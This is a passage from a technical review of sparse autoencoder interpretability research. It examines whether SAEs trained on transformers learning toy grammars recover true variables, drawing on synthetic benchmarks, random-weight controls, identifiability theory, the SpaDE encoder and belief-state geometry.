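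Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when k is too high. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 50 known directions, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs that used an average of 5, 11 or 18 latents. The SAE with 11 recovered every direction. The SAE with 18 mixed some directions together but still learned many correctly. With 5, the mixing affected every latent. An SAE can therefore have a handful of very good matches even when k is too high, but a high k gives more reason to doubt the rest of the dictionary, which Menon and colleagues do not describe.

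### How many latents had no explanation

Menon and colleagues report successes. They don't say how many latents they looked at or how many they failed to explain.

If 1,024 latents had nothing to do with a variable, the largest correlation among them over 10,000 independent tokens would usually be about 0.03, so chance can't plausibly explain a correlation of 0.98. The larger problem is that a list of successes doesn't show how much of the grammar the SAE recovered, or how much of the SAE the grammar explains. Menon and colleagues say they found latents for each part of speech, but the correlations they list don't include nouns or pronouns. Four latents out of 1,024 is also a very small share, even allowing for the several latents that may follow the same variable.

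In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by fixing the list of properties in advance. Their list for the chess experiments has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, they found the latent that classifies it best and computed its F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active whenever the property holds and never otherwise. Their coverage metric is the average of these scores over the whole list, so a property that no latent captures lowers it.

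They also tried to rebuild the full board. They used 1,000 games to find every latent that indicated some property with at least 95% precision, then used those latents to predict the boards in another 1,000 games. The best SAE on the chess model scored 0.85 out of 1, well above its 0.48 for coverage. The score is higher because several latents can together indicate one property. For example, one latent may indicate a knight on f3 in some positions and another may indicate it in the rest.

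Both measures would be easy to apply to grammars. The list for Dyck-2 could contain every depth up to 15 and the type of the top bracket, and the list for Expr could contain every common counter value. The second measure would be especially useful for depth, because a set of latents with different depth thresholds could encode it jointly even if no single latent tracked it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their list still reflects what the researchers thought of, as would a list of grammar variables.

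### Untrained transformers as a control

Even a complete set of matches could come from the strings and not from anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and their co-workers tested for this by training SAEs on transformers that had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

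- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- a model with random weights but the original token embeddings
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, where they expected scores at the level of chance

The researchers trained top-k SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A large language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers. Only the scores for the version with noisy embeddings fell to near chance.

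This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because a random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that is active on a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. Latents from the random models tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They stress that SAEs may well find more in trained models than in random ones, and that their result concerns average interpretability scores.

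The difference between trained and random weights also depends on model size and subject matter. Random weights scored noticeably lower than trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for a one-layer transformer. The difference was large in Karvonen and colleagues' board games.

| Game | Model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
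| Chess | Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Chess | Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Othello | Random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Othello | Trained | 0.52 | 0.95 |

A likely reason is that a network has to compute the position from the moves. In the English grammar, by contrast, the part of speech can be read directly from the token. The variables of Dyck-2 and Expr fall somewhere between these two cases.

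Menon and colleagues report no control with random weights, which would take little compute on models this small. With random embeddings, the ten adjectives would have unrelated vectors, so a latent for all ten should disappear. If only the other weights were randomised, the adjective latent might well remain. That would show that the category was already in the trained embeddings and that the first block had not computed it.

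The depth latents may partly reflect a signal that the first block carries even before training. An untrained attention head usually gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so its output is close to an average over the string so far. Bhattamishra and colleagues' hand-designed transformer used such an average to obtain depth divided by position. Without the control, we don't know how much of the 0.924 this signal could account for.

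A related control leaves the model unchanged and restricts the SAE, as in the earlier tests of SAEs whose dictionary directions barely moved from their random starting values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes SAEs with fixed random encoder directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. For the grammars, one could take 1,024 random directions, compute their best correlation with each variable, and measure how much the trained SAE improves on it. This comparison matters more than usual at k = 128, because the training objective only weakly favours one set of directions over another.

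### Strings unlike the training data

Menon and colleagues generated all their strings from the same grammar with the same probabilities. A description of a latent that holds for these strings may fail on valid strings that the grammar rarely produces.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found failures of this kind in Dyck languages, though without using SAEs. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. One method kept only the few dimensions in which these vectors varied most. Another replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They fitted both simplifications to a sample of training strings, then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

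On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified models to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified models often disagreed with it. At nesting depths beyond 10, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified models again matched it less closely.

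Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer differences that the model needs for harder strings. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even rules out half of the wrong brackets, which may be enough for short, familiar strings. A researcher who tested only those strings would have found that the explanation matched the model almost perfectly, and would have misjudged what the model does on other strings.

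Their experiments also give some support to the depth latents. The first layer of their models appeared to compute each bracket's depth, and the second appeared to use it to find the most recent unclosed bracket. This would explain why a Dyck-2 model represents depths as large as 11 even though, under the grammar, the next bracket doesn't depend on how many brackets lie outside the current one. We would also expect to find this depth information in the first block's output, where Menon and colleagues put their SAEs.

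The corresponding test on a latent is easy to run with a PCFG. One can keep the rules but change the probabilities to generate strings that are long but shallow, or short but deeply nested. Depth, position and their ratio are easier to distinguish in these strings than in ordinary samples. If the latent for depth 11 keeps its correlation of 0.924 on both kinds of string, depth is a much better explanation than it is now. If it starts to follow position, the original match was partly a product of the strings Menon and colleagues sampled.

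## Why good reconstruction does not guarantee the right latents

Menon and colleagues searched for matched latents only in SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, meaning that the model still generates valid strings from the SAE's output. This filter is sensible, since an SAE that loses most of the information in an activation vector can't reveal much about the model. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee recovery, which means that the latents match the variables the model uses. Neither does low reconstruction error, which means that the SAE's output is close to the original vector. An SAE can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another.

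A Dyck-2 model could have two-dimensional activations in which the first coordinate is 10 or −10 and has no effect on the next token, while the second is 1 or −1 and indicates which type of bracket must close next. An SAE that reproduces the first coordinate and always outputs 0 for the second explains 99% of the variance (100/101), but a model running on that reconstruction picks the wrong closing bracket half the time. An SAE that keeps only the second coordinate explains 1% of the variance, and the model still closes every bracket correctly.

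The latents are not necessarily right just because the model still generates valid strings, either. The trivial SAE with two latents per coordinate leaves the model's output unchanged, but its latents depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### How training choices affect reconstruction accuracy

Menon and colleagues trained L1-regularised and top-k SAEs in four variants, which differ in what they normalise. One variant also has a pre-bias, a learned vector that the SAE adds to the input before encoding and subtracts after decoding. The table shows the percentage of valid strings, averaged over all hidden sizes and sparsity settings.

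| Variant | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, top-k | Expr, L1 | Expr, top-k | English, L1 | English, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.01 | 49.27 | 33.31 | 99.88 | 0.29 | 92.46 |
| Input and decoder normalised, with pre-bias | 0.00 | 3.48 | 6.50 | 69.14 | 1.13 | 50.12 |
| Input normalised | 0.01 | 50.02 | 0.06 | 99.76 | 0.01 | 80.79 |
| Input and reconstruction normalised | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

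The paper concludes that the results are highly sensitive to training choices and that "no clear trend is visible" across languages, regularisation methods or normalisation settings. The numbers support the first claim, but they do contain trends. Top-k scores higher than L1 in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in the exception both methods fail almost completely. For top-k, the order of the variants is also nearly the same in every language. SAEs with no normalisation or only a normalised input do best, those with a pre-bias do worse, and those with a normalised reconstruction fail. Most of the irregular results are for L1. For example, normalising the input on Expr lowers the L1 score from 33.31% to 0.06%, but lowers the top-k score by only 0.12 points.

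Menon and colleagues do not explain why accuracy collapses when they normalise both the input and the reconstruction. It may collapse because fixed-length reconstructions lose the original vectors' lengths. The second block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a vector with the right direction but the wrong length changes the relative contributions of the two blocks.

Whenever top-k works at all, Expr scores highest and Dyck-2 lowest. The grammars' rules may explain this. While the Expr counter is above 0, every operator and digit is allowed, so a string can be invalid only if it ends at the wrong point. A score of 99.88% therefore shows little more than that the reconstructions preserve the signal for the end of the expression. In Dyck-2, any closing bracket can have the wrong type, and one mistake makes the whole string invalid. If a model made an error on 1% of tokens, only about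 49% of its 70-token strings would be valid.

The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between SAEs. A score of 49.27% could mean that every Dyck-2 SAE produced about half its strings correctly, or that half of the SAEs were nearly perfect and the rest failed. Accuracy must have varied among the L1 SAEs for Expr, because the one with the "last token" latent had to score far above their 33% average to pass the accuracy filter.

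The gap between top-k and L1 is also hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't hold the number of active latents constant. Some of the top-k SAEs had a loose limit of k = 128, while an L1 coefficient λ that is too large pushes nearly all latents to zero. Part of the gap may therefore come from the researchers' choices of k and λ.

### Larger SAEs and the power law in loss

After a fixed number of training iterations, the reconstruction loss of the top-k SAEs falls as a power law in the number of latents h:

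loss ≈ a × h^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants, so each doubling of h multiplies the loss by 2^(−b). Menon and colleagues compare this with an earlier power law between reconstruction loss and the L1 penalty, and take it as a sign that their small setup behaves like more complex ones. The evidence is modest because the hidden sizes run from 128 to 1,024, only three doublings, and many smooth curves look like power laws over such a short range.

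The power law is also little evidence that the SAEs preserve the model's behaviour. Menon and colleagues report it for all four top-k variants, including the one with normalised inputs and reconstructions, whose average accuracy is below 0.4% in every language. In that variant, the loss fell predictably as latents were added, but the model still generated almost only invalid strings.

### When the data cannot determine the variables

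Even perfect reconstruction may leave the true variables undetermined. Variables are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general negative result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose that a program draws two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from the same bell curve centred on 0, and uses them to set the width and height of a shape in a picture. Now define

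u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees and reverses one of them. The new numbers, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes width with height. A second program could draw u₁ and u₂, undo the change and make pictures with exactly the same probabilities. An autoencoder that receives only the pictures therefore cannot identify which program made them, even from an unlimited number of pictures.

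The theorem applies to any two or more independent variables with a probability density, not only to bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to transform such variables so that every new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can stretch uniformly distributed variables into bell curves, rotate them, and reverse the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues leave open that a method can find the right latents in practice, but they argue that success depends on an inductive bias, an assumption built into the method, that suits the data. Extra information, such as which samples belong together, can also narrow the possibilities.

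The experiments in "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" support this point. They covered more than 12,000 autoencoders trained on images made from known variables, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the method. The paper also found no way to identify the good models without access to the true variables.

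Menon and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to expect similar trouble with SAEs, but it does not apply directly because it assumes independent variables with a probability density. Depth is a whole number, and a token's possible parts of speech are mutually exclusive. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables but do not prove one. More importantly, the theorem allows any relation between the variables and the data, while an SAE models each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. If the relation is linear and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, older results show that the variables are identifiable.

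Sparsity can rule out the rotation in the example. Suppose each activation vector contains one of two concepts, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary has these two entries. Another has the same entries rotated by 45 degrees, and also needs their opposites because latents cannot be negative. For the input (3, 0), the two dictionaries compare as follows.

| | True directions | Rotated directions |
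|---|---|---|
| Latents needed for exact reconstruction | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of those latents | 3 | 4.24 |
| Squared error with k = 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Squared error with k = 2 | 0 | 0 |

An L1 penalty favours the true directions, and so does a limit of k = 1. A limit of k = 2 does not distinguish between the dictionaries, and k = 128 has the same weakness in a 128-dimensional space.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong latents. In the English grammar, "this token is an adjective" and "the next token must be a noun" are true at exactly the same positions. If the model stored these facts along two perpendicular directions with strength 1 each, an SAE with a separate latent for each fact would need two activations summing to 2. An SAE that merged them into one latent would reconstruct the vector just as well with a single activation of about 1.41. Training would favour the merged latent because it is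 sparser.

The same pressure to merge concepts is weaker when two concepts often occur together but not always. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between concepts in their synthetic data raised the variance SAEs explained and slightly lowered the accuracy of individual latents. This is what we would expect if the SAEs were merging related concepts.

### Different latents from different random seeds

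Even when the training objective has one best dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the result depends on the random starting weights. They trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, first for the encoder vectors and then for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and only 42% of the latents met this standard.

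After seven more SAEs were trained, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two much larger SAEs, each with 131,000 latents and trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on one or a few characters inside longer words. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the activations contain more concepts than the dictionary has latents, and each run captures a different selection. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the loss function's many local optima, where training can settle. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than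 the one true list of concepts.

They also found that overlap falls with larger SAEs and higher k, and rises with longer training. L1-regularised SAEs agreed more across seeds than top-k ones, even at the same sparsity. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, however, top-k SAEs reconstructed more accurately than L1-regularised ones, so better reconstruction need not mean more agreement across seeds.

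Menon and colleagues report no comparison between SAEs trained from different seeds. Their SAEs are tiny, which should increase agreement between runs, but k = 128 should reduce it. The comparison would be more informative on a grammar than on web text, because one could check whether every run finds a latent for adjectives even if the other latents change. Agreement would still not prove that the latents are right, because all the runs may merge two concepts if doing so lowers the loss.

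### Tests with ground-truth directions

A grammar gives the value of each variable at every token, such as a depth of 4, but not the direction in activation space that represents it, if there is one. Researchers can therefore use a grammar to test whether a latent is active on the right tokens, but not whether its dictionary entry is the right vector. To test both, they have to build the activations themselves from known directions.

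*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation vector is a sum of about 20 of them on average, with varying strengths. The researchers gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so that both settings matched the truth. They compared four kinds:

- TopK, a top-k SAE with k = 20
- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs
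- JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and requires each to reconstruct the input by itself

When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions.

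TopK found nearly all of the directions, so the data must have contained enough information to identify them, and the other three methods failed because of how they were trained. TopK's success is also surprising, because the number of active directions varied between samples, which BatchTopK can accommodate and TopK cannot. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

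Recovery was much worse when some directions were far more common than others, as the researchers expect in real models. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A rare direction contributes little to the average error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them with little effect on that error.

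The true directions with the right strengths would explain everything, so one could object that 67% or 71% is not very good reconstruction. In a follow-up comparison that partly answers this objection, the researchers ran the same four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger synthetic test, and measured the average similarity between each true direction and its closest dictionary entry. Three of the results have almost equal reconstruction.

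| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |

A researcher who knew only the variance explained would have no reason to choose between them.

The results favour TopK, the type of SAE that Menon and colleagues used most, but its advantage may not extend to real models. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with partly frozen random weights scored close to fully trained ones. The researchers therefore regard TopK's success on synthetic data as an artefact of the simplified setup. That conclusion seems too strong, because TopK also led on the more realistic SynthSAEBench, and the scores available for Gemma can't show which directions an SAE has recovered.

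SynthSAEBench includes complications that the simpler test leaves out. About two thirds of its 16,384 directions form hierarchies, in which a specific concept can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some concepts exclude one another, and others tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents, because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

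The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was treated as a detector for its closest true concept. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the SAEs recovered less of the information than probes did, as in the chess experiments.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of how accurate an SAE's latents were. Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their latents were among the least accurate. These SAEs choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution and look for the next in what remains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the directions less well. They appear to use accidental overlaps between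 directions to reduce the remaining error.

The ranking of SAE types varies between studies. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, but when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran the same benchmark, they had the lowest average similarity of the four types. Each study used its own training settings, and the measures differed slightly. The geometry of the concepts can also affect which type does best.

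All these tests assume that concepts are single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for every concept in a real model, and that nobody knows how many concepts to include or how strongly to correlate them. The results are most useful as evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still recover the concepts poorly, even when the assumptions behind SAEs are true.

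### Whether benchmark scores track true quality

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests whether the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations, are more reliable than reconstruction. The study compares the benchmark scores of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven sparsity levels, with their true quality, measured by how closely their dictionary entries align with the ground-truth directions.

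Three of the benchmarks have a synthetic equivalent. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept using only a few latents and measures its accuracy. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for related classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant concept, removes the latents linked to that concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

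The table gives rank correlations between benchmark scores and true quality, for concepts common enough that the SAEs should have learned them. A value of 1 means the benchmark ranks the SAEs in exactly the right order, and a negative value means better SAEs tend to get worse scores.

| Benchmark | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
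| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but TPP is unrelated to it at its usual setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but even with that setting it ranks the study's artificial "oracle" SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle should rank first, because its dictionary consists of true directions and its latents have exactly the right values. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores based on 500 latents unexpectedly decline as training proceeds.

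These results are mildly encouraging for tests on grammars. Correlating one latent with a grammar variable is close to sparse probing with a single latent, whose scores correlated at 0.70 with true quality. But sparse probing scores become nearly identical across SAEs long before the SAEs are perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the average alignment of their dictionary entries with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

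The adjective latent in the English grammar could have the same problem. It is active at the right times, with a correlation of 0.985, but its dictionary entry may be a poor match for the direction the model uses. One could train a linear probe on the part-of-speech labels and compare the probe's direction with the entry, though the probe would be an imperfect reference because the second block may not use the direction it finds.

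## How the geometry of a concept decides which autoencoder finds it

No type of SAE did best in every synthetic test, possibly because each type suits a different arrangement of concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* makes this argument mathematically. An SAE's encoder restricts the shape of the region where a latent can be active. If a concept occupies a region of a different shape, no single latent can match it exactly, even if the model represents the concept clearly.

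### Encoders as projections

The encoder gives each latent a score, W_enc x + b_enc, and then applies the function σ to the scores. In most SAEs, σ projects the scores onto a fixed set, meaning that it returns the vector in the set closest to them. For ReLU, the set contains every vector with no negative entries. For top-k, the vectors must also have at most k non-zero entries.

The earlier example with four latents had scores of (1.30, 1.50, 1.98, −0.14). The closest vector with no negative entries is (1.30, 1.50, 1.98, 0), which is the output of ReLU. The closest vector with at most one nonzero entry is (0, 0, 1.98, 0), which is the output of top-1. JumpReLU, which has learned thresholds, is not a single projection like these, but the paper writes it as the sum of two functions that are projections up to a shift.

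The choice of σ determines where each latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is positive, which is the half-space on one side of a flat boundary (a half-plane in two dimensions). JumpReLU moves the boundary but leaves it flat. In a top-k SAE, a latent is active only where its score is among the k largest. If the latents have no separate biases, doubling x doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so each region spreads out from the origin like a wedge.

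For a latent to match a concept exactly, its region must contain all of the concept's activation vectors and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore assume that concepts are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. Top-k SAEs assume that concepts lie at different angles from the origin. Because k is the same for every input, they also assume that every concept needs about the same number of latents.

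### A concept that no half-space isolates

The researchers tested linear separability on two-dimensional data with six round clusters, each standing for a concept. The centres are 60 degrees apart and alternate between 3 units and 1 unit from the origin. If one outer centre is at (3, 0), the other two are at (−1.5, 2.6) and (−1.5, −2.6), and one inner centre is at (−1, 0).

The point (−1, 0) lies inside the triangle of the three outer centres. A half-plane that excludes all three corners excludes the whole triangle, so any ReLU latent active at this point is also active at one or more of the outer centres. Raising the activation threshold doesn't help, because it only shifts the boundary. With clusters of equal size, the F1 score for the inner cluster can't get much above 0.67. In the experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inner one.

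The top-k SAEs did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster, even though a wedge could isolate any of the six. This may be because k was too large. The smallest k tested was 4, in a space with only two dimensions, and the researchers note that top-k ended up using two latents as coordinate axes for all the data. A limit this loose has the same weakness as k = 128 in a 128-dimensional space, so the result is weak evidence about top-k SAEs with a tight limit.

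### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a concept is the number of independent directions in which its activation vectors vary. It is 1 if the vectors all lie along a line. Earlier research found that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

To test how intrinsic dimension affects SAEs, the researchers made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with equal total variance and intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Top-k SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its intrinsic dimension. A k of 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but too small to reconstruct the others well, while a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster barely restricts the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they could use more latents for some clusters than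 for others.

### SpaDE

The researchers then designed an SAE to handle both problems. They call it SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, and it computes its latents as

z = sparsemax(−λ d(x, W)), where d(x, W)ᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a location in activation space and not just a direction. The encoder scores each latent by multiplying the squared distance from x to its prototype by −λ, so closer prototypes get higher scores. Sparsemax then projects the scores onto the probability simplex by subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the resulting entries add up to 1.

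For an input at squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 4 from three prototypes, the results are:

| λ | Scores | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1.5, −4 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | −4, −6, −16 | 1, 0, 0 |

SpaDE learns λ during training, and a larger λ gives sparser latents. The loss includes a penalty equal to the sum of the latents, each multiplied by the squared distance between its prototype and the input, which pulls active prototypes towards the data. The decoder works as in other SAEs.

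SpaDE can use one latent for one input and ten for another, so it can adapt to concepts of different dimensions. Each latent is also active only in a local region. If each of the six clusters has a prototype at its centre and λ = 1, the latent for (−1, 0) is 1 at its own centre and 0 at the other five, because even the nearest of them is at a squared distance of 3. In the experiment, SpaDE's best latents had a perfect F1 score on both inner and outer clusters.

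### The test on the English grammar

The researchers used Menon and colleagues' English grammar for a test on a trained network. They trained a new transformer with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations on strings from it, padded to 128 tokens, and then trained SAEs with 256 latents on the activations between the blocks.

The parts of speech formed clusters that differed in how many dimensions accounted for 99% of their variance. Top-k SAEs therefore needed a different k for each part of speech to get the reconstruction error below 5% of that cluster's variance. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

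The tuning did not favour SpaDE. The researchers fixed its regularisation strength using the artificial clusters, while they tried a range of strengths on the grammar for the other SAEs and reported the best scores. But they designed SpaDE for clusters that differ in dimension and are hard to separate, so its success mainly shows that the design works on data with those properties.

It is less clear that the parts of speech are hard to separate. The researchers infer this from the low F1 scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but six cluster centres in 128 dimensions would normally all be corners of the shape they form, and a flat boundary can cut off any corner. This does not guarantee that the clusters can be separated, because they have some width. A linear probe trained on the true labels would test this directly. If it classified every token correctly, half-spaces would be adequate for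 this grammar, and the problem would be how the SAEs were trained.

Parts of speech also suit SpaDE because they exclude one another. Its latents always add up to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. In Dyck-2, every token has both a bracket type and a depth. With a separate prototype for each combination, 4 tokens and 15 depths would take 60 latents, whereas an SAE that adds directions could use 19. The researchers prove that one can rewrite any sparse sum of directions with weights that add up to 1 by rescaling the data and adding an empty dictionary entry. The decoder can therefore represent these sums, but the encoder may still fail to find the weights. They acknowledge that they tested only mutually exclusive concepts.

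They also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised. In the two-dimensional data, SpaDE appeared to split one cluster into two. On the grammar, it was better than the other SAEs at distinguishing *where* in a sentence a part of speech occurred. That could be useful if position reflects a word's role in the sentence, but SpaDE could also be dividing a category into fragments that matter little to the model. The F1 score of the best latent can't distinguish these cases, because it ignores all the other latents.

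### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Parts of speech are discrete categories, but other quantities that a model needs may vary continuously. For data from hidden Markov models (HMMs), theory predicts the exact arrangement of these quantities. An HMM generates tokens while moving at random between hidden states. The mess3 process is an HMM with three states and three tokens, A, B and C, with one preferred token per state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's preferred token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with 0.075.

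An observer who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state, but can calculate a probability for each one. These probabilities form a belief η, which changes with every new token x according to Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, sums the entries, so the division makes the new belief sum to 1. If the three states start out equally likely, a first token A gives them weights of 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. Dividing these by their total gives the second row below.

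| Tokens so far | Belief in states 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 |
| A A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 |
| A B | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| B A | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, the probability simplex for three states. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The beliefs that can arise from mess3 form a fractal inside the triangle.

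In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on such data would represent these points linearly. Two contexts with different beliefs may imply different futures, so a model that predicts as well as possible must distinguish them. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on mess3, then used linear regression to predict the true beliefs from the final activations. The regression found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the pattern collapsed to the centre, so regression alone had not produced the fractal.

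The English grammar has a smaller version of the same problem. In "Dogs chase cats and", the "and" may join two objects or two verb phrases, so an ideal model would need a probability for each. None of the ten explanations that Menon and colleagues list refers to such a probability.

Beliefs are not always available at the point where a researcher places an SAE. For another process, with five hidden states, Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, but could from all the layers together. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for mess3, the activations after the attention component of a one-layer transformer form a different fractal from the true beliefs. Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens, and the activations match the true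 beliefs only after the MLP.

The match is also approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on mess3 and found that the error in recovering the beliefs fell steadily over most of 10 million training steps. In a run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and seemed to level off. The network may settle on a representation close but not identical to the ideal beliefs.

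### What separate latents can represent

An SAE could represent the triangle with three dictionary entries, one for each corner. The latents would equal the three probabilities, and the sum of the entries weighted by those latents would reproduce every belief exactly. But all three latents would be active on almost every token, because no state's probability ever reaches zero.

If only one latent can be active, these entries would poorly reconstruct a belief such as (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The SAE could reduce its error by placing many entries across the triangle, each for a small region of similar beliefs. A researcher who inspected one of these latents might reasonably label it "B after A" and never discover that it was part of a triangle.

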